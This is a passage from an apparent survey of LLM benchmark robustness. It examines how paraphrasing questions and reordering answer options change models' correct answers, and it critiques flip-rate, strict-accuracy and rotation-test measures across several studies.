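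Across the real models, the shuffled scores had a spread of 40.3 points, and the observed scores had a spread of 32.0. Differences in accuracy are therefore more than enough to explain the spread in strict scores. Haiku's strict score of 50% is low, but it gives no reason to think Haiku is more fragile than another model with 86% accuracy would be.

The actual strict scores also averaged about nine points above the shuffled baseline, and for six of the eight models in this analysis the difference was too large to put down to chance. A model that fails one version of a theorem is especially likely to fail other versions of it. This clustering raises strict accuracy, so the nine points are not a sign of extra fragility. The nine models average 93% accuracy and 74% strict accuracy, which puts the baseline at roughly 65%. If each model's failures had all fallen on a few theorems, strict accuracy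 would have been close to 93%. The real failures are therefore only about a third of the way from random scatter to complete concentration.

### The Conditional Inconsistency Rate

Thomas and Thomas wanted a measure that differences in accuracy could not distort. Their Conditional Inconsistency Rate is the share of theorems answered correctly in original form for which the model gets at least one rewording wrong. It is an any-flip rate that excludes rewordings that failed the audit.

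All nine models answered 43 of the 50 theorems correctly in original form. Of these 43, DeepSeek V3 flipped on 2 (4.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 18 (41.9%). Haiku's rate was nine times as high, but one more flip by DeepSeek would have reduced that ratio to six.

The ranking was the same on the full set of 103 theorems. All the models answered 84 of these correctly in original form, and the failure rates on those 84 were 9.5% for DeepSeek (8 theorems) and 41.7% for Haiku (35). Thomas and Thomas call the 103-theorem set independent, but it includes the original 50 theorems. If the 43 shared theorems are among the 84 and their results did not change, DeepSeek failed on 6 of the other 41 (15%) and Haiku on 17 (41%). The gap remains large on these new theorems, but the ratio between the two rates falls to about three.

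Thomas and Thomas also sampled eight answers to each version at a temperature of 0.7 to separate lasting effects of the wording from chance. They counted a flip as systematic if at most a quarter of the answers to a rewording were right, and as random if the share was between a quarter and three quarters. Haiku's flip rate was 37.5% counting both kinds and 35.4% counting only systematic flips. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates were 12.8% and 10.6%. The difference is one theorem for each model, so random sampling explains very few of the flips.

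| Model | Mean accuracy | Strict accuracy | Systematic flips among theorems first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 82% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 80% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 82% | 8.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.4% | 80% | 10.0% (one run) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.3% | 78% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 74% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0% | 78% | 18.4% (one run) |
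| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 50% | 35.4% |

The table omits Llama 3.3 70B, which has no figure for systematic flips. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, have no usable temperature setting, so their figures include every flip in a single run.

### Does conditioning remove the problem?

Compounding still affects Thomas and Thomas's rate. They argue that the objection "cannot be stated" against it because a model's denominator includes only theorems the model gets right, but this guarantees correct answers only on the original wording. Models can still differ in their accuracy on the rewordings, and that accuracy compounds. If each rewording has an independent 5% chance of losing a correct answer, the rate is 5% with one rewording, 14% with three and 30% with seven.

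Compounding could account for the size of the gap on the 43 shared theorems. The models' accuracy there ranges from 87% to 97%. With six rewordings and independent errors, those accuracies would give flip rates of about 57% and 17%, a gap of 40 points. The observed gap is 37 points, although both observed rates are lower, as expected when failures cluster. Haiku seems to lose correct answers more often per rewording, but the size of the measured gap also depends on how many rewordings a model has to answer correctly.

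Lucky answers are another problem. Thomas and Thomas describe the theorems in the denominator as ones the model demonstrably knows, but a single right answer to a true-or-false question is weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose a model knows 40 theorems perfectly and guesses at random on every version of another ten. It will get about five of those ten right in their original form, and for each of those five it has a 1 in 64 chance of also getting all six rewordings right. The model's rate will be about 11%, even though it answers every version of the 40 theorems it knows correctly.

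Ok and colleagues found evidence of something similar when they reordered options. Items tended to flip when the model's two most probable options were nearly tied in the original order, and this also held for items the model first answered correctly. Many of the lost answers were therefore never secure. Sampling the original question several times would screen out some lucky answers, but not those that are right only because the original wording suits the model.

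The flip rate also depends on which answer is correct. All of the theorems are true, so a model that always answered "true" would have a perfect flip rate of 0%. Thomas and Thomas checked for this by making a subtly false version of each of the 50 theorems and rewording those too. Neither Sonnet nor Haiku simply favoured "true". Sonnet's flip rate was 12.8% on the true statements and 6.7% on the false ones, and Haiku's was 39.6% and 14.6%. They interpret this difference as a loss of theorems that the models know. Unfamiliar wording may instead make a model more inclined to answer "false", which would increase flips on true statements and reduce them on false ones. Haiku is less stable than Sonnet on both kinds, but the gap is 27 points on true statements and 8 on false ones.

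Finally, the rate is correlated with accuracy. Its rank correlation with accuracy on the original statements is −0.57, compared with 0.65 for strict accuracy, so conditioning has weakened the link only slightly. With only nine models, neither correlation is precise. The workshop abstract of *FormInv* describes the rate as "largely orthogonal to accuracy", but in the full paper Thomas and Thomas write that it still tracks capability.

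More capable models may really be more stable, so such a correlation need not be an artefact. Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate across many model-benchmark combinations. They considered whether the flip cap, the limit that accuracy places on how many items can flip, could explain it. On four-option questions the cap has no effect when accuracy is 75% or lower, yet the correlation in that range was still −0.88.

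That rules out the cap as a full explanation, but it doesn't rule out compounding. Suppose a model sees each question in four option orders, answers independently each time, and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. Its flip rate will be 98% at 25% accuracy and 68% at 75% accuracy. Flip rates would therefore fall as accuracy rises even if errors were random.

### Which comparisons survive

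The safest comparison uses items that both models first answered correctly, with the same variants of each. A difference in flip rates then comes from the models' answers, not from one model facing harder items or more variants. The results on the 43 shared theorems meet this standard. They support the conclusion that Haiku is less stable than DeepSeek V3 under these rewordings, but not that it is nine times as fragile in general. Repeated sampling also distinguishes Haiku from the other models that Thomas and Thomas sampled repeatedly, but not from DeepSeek R1, which they ran only once and whose margin of error overlaps with Haiku's. The models with rates between 8% and 18% are too close to rank.

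When the comparison is restricted to shared items, adding a weak model removes every theorem that it gets wrong and leaves mostly easy ones. Flip rates on those theorems may be a poor guide to flip rates on harder material. Thomas and Thomas also tested 100 harder theorems, on which the models' accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%. The standard deviation of a model's results within a theorem averaged 22.2%, compared with 10.1% on the easier ones. Part of that increase is also arithmetic, because this measure tends to rise as accuracy falls towards 50%.

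To compare strict scores from different studies, researchers can recalculate them at a common *k*, as in *τ-bench*, and report the shuffled baseline alongside each score. A strict accuracy of 70% indicates strongly clustered errors if the baseline is 40%, but errors spread almost at random if the baseline is 68%.

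## How often does rewording a question change a correct answer?

The share of correct answers that a model loses when questions are reworded depends on the questions, the number of rewordings and how far they stray from the original. With careful paraphrases, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lost about a tenth of its correct answers to competition mathematics problems and about a third to obscure factual questions. With more rewordings that strayed further from the original, Microsoft's Phi-4 lost more than half of its correct answers to grade-school problems. Average scores, where researchers reported them, rarely fell by more than ten points.

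### Thirteen models and validated paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues drew random samples from four benchmarks: 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases. Each time it received a random hint, either about structure (reorder the clauses, switch between active and passive) or about tone (formal, casual, inquisitive). A paraphrase then had to pass three filters:

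1. It shared less than 80% of its words with the original.
2. GPT-4.1 mini, now acting as a judge, agreed that both versions asked for the same thing.
3. A separate model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, found that each version implied the other.

Human annotators agreed with this pipeline on 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked, depending on the benchmark.

The 13 models, which range from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1 and are no longer the newest, wrote free-form answers with greedy decoding. On the two factual benchmarks, four language models graded each reply, and a grade counted only if at least three of them agreed. This rule seems to have removed different questions for different models. GPT-4.1's TruthfulQA results cover 405 questions and Qwen3-0.6B's only 343, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

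The table shows three of the models, with both of the conflicting strict figures for the mathematical benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Headline | Mean | Strict | Any-variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 19.8% | 17.4% | 7.6% | 31.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 4.2% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
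| | GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% or 87.2% | 96.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 94.0% | 89.2% | 68.8% or 86.0% | 96.8% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 94.2% | 88.9% | 67.9% or 86.0% | 96.7% |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% or 88.1% | 96.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 78.3% | 68.8% or 75.7% | 86.1% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 92.5% | 87.7% | 76.7% or 86.3% | 94.5% |

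Averages changed little, but strict accuracy is much lower than headline accuracy. GPT-4.1 drops from 38.3% to 25.0% on SimpleQA, losing roughly 35% of its correct answers, and from 76.3% to 58.5% on TruthfulQA, losing roughly 23%.

The share of questions that received conflicting labels is less clear. Faghih and colleagues report a maximum of 47%, for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K. But in their flip-rate table, the same model has conflicting labels on 64% of the questions it first got right and 66% of the rest. Its overall rate must be between those two, so the true maximum is probably well above 47%. GPT-4.1's TruthfulQA results are also inconsistent. It was right on at least one paraphrase for 85.7% of questions and on all paraphrases for 58.5%, so at least 27% of questions must have conflicting labels, yet the reported rate is 21%.

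A model that answers a question correctly may decline to answer a paraphrase of it rather than give a false answer. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o declined to answer 55.8% of the original questions and 63.6% of the paraphrases. Its share of correct answers fell by 2.4 points and its share of incorrect answers by 5.3. Under strict accuracy, a refusal and a false answer count the same, although a refusal usually does less harm.

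### Why wrong answers recover too

Rewording also turns wrong answers into right ones. GPT-4.1 answered about 398 of 1,040 SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording. Scoring each question by the most frequent label across its paraphrases removed about 45 of these correct answers and added about 46 others, which raised the score by 0.1 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, it removed about 18 correct answers and added about 13.

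Rewording a question would turn some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct even if the original wording were no easier or harder than any other. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in any given wording. The chance that it gets the original right and a paraphrase wrong is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, and the chance of the reverse is also 21%. These two chances are equal whatever the model's chance of success. If clearly more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right between the original and a single paraphrase, the original must be easier for the model.

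The original GSM8K questions do seem easier than the paraphrases, because mean accuracy fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. One possible reason is contamination, where the benchmark's questions and answers were in the models' training data. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorized wording cannot explain why rewording also turns some wrong answers into correct ones. It could still explain why more answers change from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct. A small share of faulty paraphrases could also explain this, and would lower every model's score by a similar amount.

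### Multiple-choice questions

Lunardi and colleagues ran a much larger test of 34 models on nearly 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question and kept the options and their order the same. On average, a model chose more than one option across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. These figures include switches between two wrong options. Models rarely chose three different options (1.6% to 4.8% of questions), and even more rarely chose all four.

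Average accuracy across all models and benchmarks also fell, from about 59% on the original questions to 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, although the two figures come from somewhat different sets of questions. To test each model separately, Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly picking one wording of every question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original benchmark than on the typical mixed version, 5 scored about the same and 1 scored lower.

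The models whose scores did not change may not be robust. Six of the 34 scored about 24% on average, with almost identical figures on each benchmark, as they would if they nearly always picked the same option number. Rewording the questions can't lower the score of a model that does this. Without these six, the average fall would be closer to six points.

Rewording the questions mostly preserved the ranking of the models. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. This is partly because average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so a fall of about five points for most models left the order largely intact. Such a fall could still reverse the order of two models that are a point apart.

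Lunardi and colleagues suspect contamination because more models tended to lose accuracy on older benchmarks. But the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant, and only six benchmarks were unlikely to give a conclusive result.

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found similar drops in accuracy with a single paraphrase per question. The test used about 600 school science questions and two models with seven billion parameters, each of which answered questions the other had paraphrased. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90% to 84% on the easier set and from 89% to 83% on the harder one. Mistral-7B fell from 84% to 74% and from 75% to 69%. Paraphrasing also turned some wrong answers into right ones for both models, but the reverse was more common. Manual inspection found that a few paraphrases added or left out information,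 which may explain part of the drop.

### Selecting unstable questions

Minjoon Choi built *RoParQ* only from questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered reliably in some wordings but not in others. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the original and both paraphrases in eight random option orders each, for 24 answers per question. It passed a wording only if all eight answers were right, and Choi kept the questions on which it passed one or two of the three wordings.

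The share of questions Choi kept is a measure of instability, and it was 24% for general knowledge and 39% for mathematics. Yet Llama's average accuracy varied only between 77.0% and 79.2% across the three wordings on general knowledge, and between 53.8% and 59.7% on mathematics. Since one wrong answer in any option order is enough to fail a wording, the shares also reflect sensitivity to the order of the options.

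Choi's published score, XParaCon, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings. A higher score is better, and each extra point means the average deviation is half as large.

| Model | XParaCon, general knowledge | Average deviation | XParaCon, mathematics | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.43 | 9 points | 5.16 | 3 points |
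| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.27 | 10 points | 3.76 | 7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.19 | 22 points | 1.92 | 26 points |

Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest score of the ten models on both parts, but this was almost inevitable because the selected questions were all ones it had been unstable on. The comparison between the other nine models is more informative. None of the scores measures how often these models would be unstable on an ordinary benchmark.

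### Changing words and changing sentence structure

A paraphrase usually changes both vocabulary and grammar. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, separated the two. In one version of each question, a language model replaced words with synonyms. In the other, a grammar parser found the structural changes a sentence allowed, such as from active to passive, and the language model made one of them without replacing the words.

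The researchers tested 23 models on MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. In SQuAD, the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and the F1 score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference. AMEGA scores free-form answers about clinical cases against medical guidelines.

| Benchmark | Average fall, synonyms | Average fall, structure | Kendall's tau, synonyms | Kendall's tau, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
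| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.89 | 0.87 |

They conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on familiar grammar. The MMLU result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the synonyms also changed the answer options. In a question about Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, became "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate. The grammatical versions may also have stayed closer to the originals, because many sentences allow few structural changes. On SQuAD, where the synonyms left the answer phrase in the passage untouched, synonym and grammatical changes had similar effects.

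The grading method can exaggerate these drops in score. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that models looked much more sensitive to prompt changes when fixed rules extracted and matched their answers than when another language model judged them. The rules often missed valid answers. The SQuAD results fit this pattern. When synonyms replaced the original words, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 4.5 points when graded by exact match with the reference answer, but by only 1.9 points on a measure of similarity in meaning. This concern applies less to Faghih and colleagues' factual results, because language models graded those.

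### Bolder rewordings

Thakur and colleagues allowed much more drastic changes. They took 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems, and reworded each problem an average of 20 times. Some versions put the problem in an artist's or detective's world, some turned it into a program, and some broke it up into a series of smaller questions. Phi-4 correctly answered a problem about the total thickness of four books in its original form, in a polite form and in a version about an artist's studio. When the problem was broken up into a series of questions, Phi-4 answered that there was not enough information.

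| Model and benchmark | Headline | Strict | Any-variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 93.4% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU | 81.2% | 23.4% | 97.0% |
| Granite-34B-Code, MMLU | 46.4% | 5.8% | 89.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard | 9.0% | 0.0% | 46.6% |

Across eight models and three benchmarks, strict accuracy averaged 74.7 points below any-variant accuracy. The gaps in Faghih and colleagues' test were much smaller, but that test used eight rewordings rather than twenty, so models had fewer chances to fail. Some of the twenty rewordings were also much further from the original question. Language models checked that each of the twenty kept the same answer, but no human did.

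The effect depended heavily on the type of rewording. Models lost 48.9% of their correct answers when a problem was broken into smaller questions, and 11.7% when whitespace was added. Even 11.7% is surprisingly high, since added whitespace changes no words. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* reports that the most stable of its four pathology systems changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence framing the task varied.

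Models also lost some correct answers they had given with high confidence. Thakur and colleagues used the average probability of the tokens in the original answer as a rough measure of confidence and divided the answers into three groups. Models lost 38.1% of the correct answers in the lowest group and 18.5% in the highest.

They also conclude that rewording affects strong and weak models in opposite ways. Wherever headline accuracy was above 60%, the model lost more questions than it gained. Below that, losses were larger in half of the cases and gains in the other half. Much of this pattern follows from how they count. They count a question as lost if a single rewording fails and as gained if a single rewording succeeds, and a model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5% of questions. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of success on every wording of every question. With 20 rewordings, its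 headline accuracy would be 95%, its strict accuracy about 34% and its any-variant accuracy almost 100%. It would lose 61 points and gain 5, even though the original wording was no easier for it than the others.

These rewordings came from a fixed list of types. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) instead trains a model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning but make another model answer wrongly. In a test on simple factual questions, the harmful paraphrases were about as long and as grammatically complex as the harmless ones, so neither feature explained the failures. This kind of search can show that a harmful paraphrase exists, but not how often users would write one.

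### Does one correct answer reveal hidden knowledge?

Because a free-form answer is rarely right by luck, Faghih and colleagues interpret any-variant accuracy as a sign of latent knowledge, information a model has but cannot always retrieve. GPT-4.1, for instance, answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 20.4% of the SimpleQA questions it had missed in the original wording.

This reasoning is most convincing on SimpleQA. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-1.7B gave incorrect answers to 78% of the original questions, so it did guess, but it answered at least one paraphrase correctly for only 4.7% of questions. Blind guessing evidently succeeds very rarely on this benchmark, even with several attempts, and cannot account for GPT-4.1's 49.2%.

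But a model can also guess from partial knowledge. If it knows only that an event took place within a certain five-year period and picks one of those years at random each time, it has an 83% chance of naming the correct year at least once over eight paraphrases, even though it does not know the year. Yes-or-no questions are even easier to guess, whether or not the model has to write out its reply.

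On a four-option multiple-choice question, a random guesser has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts and a 99.7% chance in twenty. The 99.7% figure is higher than the any-variant accuracy of every model that Thakur and colleagues tested on MMLU. Granite-34B-Code's score of 89.6% is therefore no evidence that it can answer nearly 90% of the questions without guessing. For the same reason, *INFUSER* (2026), which counts successes over repeated attempts at reasoning problems, leaves out purely multiple-choice benchmarks.

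More attempts raise the score on free-form problems too. A model with only a 3% chance of solving each version of a problem has a 46% chance of solving at least one of twenty, about the same as Mistral-7B's any-variant accuracy on MATH-Hard. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to limit the number of attempts, since flawed reasoning will eventually produce a correct solution by chance.

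Faghih and colleagues reply that their measure differs from repeated sampling because greedy decoding gives each paraphrase a single fixed answer. However, answers can still vary by chance from one wording to another. If a model gives several answers similar probabilities, a small change of wording may change which one it outputs, much as a random draw would.

Counting only the successes is also one-sided, because if one correct reply is enough to credit a model with knowledge, one incorrect reply could equally be enough to credit it with a false belief. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a related bias in multiple-choice tests that score each option by its most favourable phrasing. Paraphrasing only the correct option inflated scores by 5 to 9 points, so a fair test must paraphrase the wrong options too.

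The most frequent result across paraphrases is a better guide than the best result to whether a question's wording caused a wrong answer. If the original wording was the only obstacle, GPT-4.1 should answer most paraphrases correctly. Of the roughly 642 SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 missed in the original wording, it got about 131 right on at least one paraphrase, but "correct" was the most frequent label for only about 46. The original wording was probably the obstacle for those 46, but an unsteady guess is at least as plausible an explanation for the other 85.

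Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden knowledge directly. They told seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question several times and use the paraphrases to answer it. Six of the models gave more correct answers, but often because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its incorrect ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so it was right in a smaller share of its attempts. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 points with almost no increase in incorrect answers, which suggests it recalled some answers it had previously missed, but this gain is only about a fifth of the 11-point gap between its headline and any-variant accuracy.

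## How often does the answer depend on the order of the options or of the prompt examples?

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question doesn't change its wording, so it raises few of the doubts that paraphrasing does about whether the question is still the same. Even so, when Hanna and Feng showed each question in every rotation of its options, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed their answers on 20% and 23% of MMLU questions, and on 6% and 8% of easier school science questions. Reordering the solved examples in a prompt changed the accuracy of early models by tens of percentage points, but there is little evidence about how it affects answers to individual questions.

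### Preferring a position and preferring a letter

A model can favour an option because of its place in the list (position bias) or because of the label in front of it (label bias). In the usual layout, the first option is always labelled A, so rotating the answers changes their positions and labels together and cannot separate the two biases. Researchers can separate them by changing either the position or the label and holding the other fixed, as in this invented example about the capital of France.

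| Change | What the model sees | Choice of a model that prefers first place | Choice of a model that prefers "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A. Paris, B. Rome, C. Madrid, D. Vienna | Paris | Paris |
| Labels only | D. Paris, A. Rome, B. Madrid, C. Vienna | Paris | Rome |
| Order only | D. Vienna, A. Paris, B. Rome, C. Madrid | Vienna | Paris |
| Ordinary rotation | A. Vienna, B. Paris, C. Rome, D. Madrid | Vienna | Vienna |

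Zheng and colleagues ran the label-only and order-only tests on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained to ignore such changes. On JudgeBench, where a model picks the better of two responses, it made the same choice 79.0% of the time when only the labels changed and 45.5% when only the order changed. Order had a stronger effect than labels on six of their seven benchmarks. These figures describe the bias that remained after training, so the relative effects of order and labels may differ in models without this training.

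Two papers from 2023 shaped this research. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested that answers change when a model is unsure between its leading options and has positional preferences, which vary from question to question. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Chujie Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to the same position and saw accuracy change greatly. They traced much of the effect to a preference for the label tokens. To correct for it, they estimated from a few reordered questions how much a model favours each letter, then divided that preference out.

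Ok and colleagues later compared remedies of both kinds on 41 open models. Answers that changed with the order leaned strongly towards the letters the model generally favoured, but dividing out this preference removed almost none of the flips. Combining the probabilities from each order with those from its reverse removed about a third. This fits their finding, mentioned above, that near-ties flip most often. When a model is uncertain, reordering the options easily changes its answer, and its letter preference influences which option it then picks.

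Models differ in which position they favour. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), models graded responses by choosing from a list of five scores. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position too often and Gemma-3-27B the last, while GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions almost evenly. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which used questions about videos, found no significant preference for the first option in the most advanced models it tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol. But models avoided the last option in 21 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark.

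A single option order is not enough to detect such a bias. Hanna and Feng also had GPT-4.1 mini score each option separately, so that it never saw an order. Its accuracy on MMLU questions whose correct answer was D was 77.4%, but rose to 82.6% when they left out questions with correct answers such as "all of the above", which usually come last. The model couldn't judge those options in isolation, which by itself looked like a bias against D. Testing each question with the correct answer in every position avoids this confusion.

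### What a rotation test removes

A model that always picks the first of four options averages 25% over the four rotations but has a strict accuracy of 0%. A model that guesses at random each time has a probability of (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%, of answering a question correctly in all four rotations.

Paraphrasing also detects a model that guesses at random, but not one that always picks the first option. The table compares four rotations of the options with four wordings that keep the options in their original order. The benchmark's correct answers are spread evenly over the positions.

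| How the model answers | Mean accuracy | Strict, four rotations | Strict, four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Guesses at random each time | 25% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rules out two wrong options, then guesses at random | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| Rules out two wrong options, then picks whichever of the others comes first | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Recognises the correct option by its style | 100% | 100% | 100% |

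This difference matters because most of these tests use greedy decoding. A model that doesn't know the answer may choose the option in the same position every time, and rewording the question won't reveal that. The six models that scored about 24% on every benchmark in Lunardi and colleagues' paraphrase test were probably doing this.

Rotating the options does not stop a model from guessing the correct one from its content, which is the same in every position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) hid the questions of a legal test and showed three models only the options, with the correct one in each of the four positions in turn. The scores averaged over the positions differed by at most about two points from those in the printed order.

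### Four rotations or all 24 orders

*MMBench* (2023), a benchmark for models that read images, introduced the rotation test under the name CircularEval. The model gets a question with *N* options up to *N* times, each time with the options rotated differently, and the question counts as solved only if the model is right every time. This is strict accuracy with the rotations as the perturbation set. Testing can stop at the first failure, so with four options a random guesser needs only 1.33 calls per question on average, while a model that is always right needs four.

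A full permutation test uses every possible order, which means 24 orders for four options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, rotations need at most 56,000 calls, while testing all orders needs about 337,000. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish test of models that read images, uses rotations partly because they need fewer calls.

Testing only rotations can miss some order effects, because the options mostly keep their neighbours. In three of the four rotations, for example, the original option B comes directly after option A. Zheng and colleagues added the reverse order to their training data to break up this pattern, and tested their models on all 24 orders. An answer that is stable under rotation may still change in one of the other 20 orders. The flip rate over rotations is therefore a lower bound on the rate over all orders,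 and strict accuracy over rotations is an upper bound on strict accuracy over all orders.

### How many answers change

Hanna and Feng used 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject, and 1,172 science questions from ARC-Challenge. The models answered at temperature zero.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
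| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

These flip rates include switches between two wrong options, but they do limit what strict accuracy can be. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same answer on 79.7% of MMLU questions, so its strict accuracy is at most 79.7%. If every flip was away from a correct answer, its strict accuracy would be 81.8% − 20.3%, or about 62%. Between 3% and 25% of its correct answers were therefore fragile.

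In Zheng and colleagues' results over all 24 orders, models chose less consistently on harder questions. Before Zheng and colleagues trained it, Llama-3.1-8B gave its most frequent choice in 82.5% of the orders on ARC-Challenge, but in only 40.0% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Random guessing would give about 36%. The larger Qwen3-32B reached 97.2% on ARC-Challenge and 59.9% on GPQA.

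*Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026) tested models on questions about videos, rotating the order of the answer options. The models answered 56.0% of questions correctly on average across the rotations, but only 34.0% correctly in every rotation. About four in ten correct answers were therefore fragile, meaning that the same question was answered wrongly in at least one other rotation.

Nalbandyan and colleagues put the correct answer at A in every question, then at B in every question, and so on. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and gave no solved examples. In a separate test, they kept the original order and sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. In the table, agreement is the share of pairs of answers to the same question in which the two answers match.

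| Model | Accuracy range, reordered | Accuracy range, resampled | Agreement, reordered | Agreement, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 70.5–75.3% | 72.6–72.9% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 63.7–69.9% | 65.6–67.1% | 76.6% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 41.1–51.6% | 44.1–46.2% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 59.2–68.7% | 63.7–64.0% | 76.2% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 38.5–52.2% | 44.4–44.9% | 65.9% | 92.5% |

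For the three Llama models, resampling the unchanged question caused about as much disagreement as reordering its options. This suggests that many of the answers that changed with the order were already uncertain. The reordering test apparently used greedy decoding, however, so the resampling figures don't measure the noise in that test.

However, accuracy varied much more under reordering, and the larger number of runs (ten against five) is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Random changes in individual answers largely cancel out in the overall accuracy, but moving every correct answer to a letter the model favours helps it on many questions at once. Qwen2 7B's accuracy differed by 13.7 percentage points between its best and worst letters, so at least 13.7% of its answers switched between right and wrong.

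Such swings can distort comparisons between models. The 405B model leads the 70B model by less than one point if one compares its lowest score with the smaller model's highest, and by almost 12 points if one compares its highest with the smaller model's lowest. Using the same positions for both models would prevent this mismatch but could still favour one of them. The largest swing was on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, where the accuracy of Mistral Nemo 12B ranged from 35.9% to 65.1%.

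High accuracy can hide position bias, a model's preference for options in a particular position. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba tested every option order on four commercial models that year and could detect the bias statistically only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, a model makes too few errors for a preference to show. A model that seems unbiased on an easy benchmark may therefore still be biased on a harder one.

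### Changes that go beyond order

Some of the largest reported losses come from tests that change more than the order of the options. Cavalin and colleagues, whose MedQA results appeared earlier, also tested four small general-purpose models on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, altering the options in the same ways as before.

| Model | ARC headline | ARC, right on 90% of variants | ARC strict | MMLU headline | MMLU, right on 90% of variants | MMLU strict |
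|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 8B | 82% | 73% | 61% | 65% | 50% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 70% | 52% | 64% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 32% | 7% | 58% | 28% | 15% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 64% | 42% | 23% | 52% | 27% | 16% |

Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72% to 7% on ARC-Challenge when a question counted only if the model answered every variant correctly. Each question had 20 to 26 variants, so a 90% threshold allows up to two failures. The model scored 32% at that threshold, so it failed only one or two variants on a quarter of the questions.

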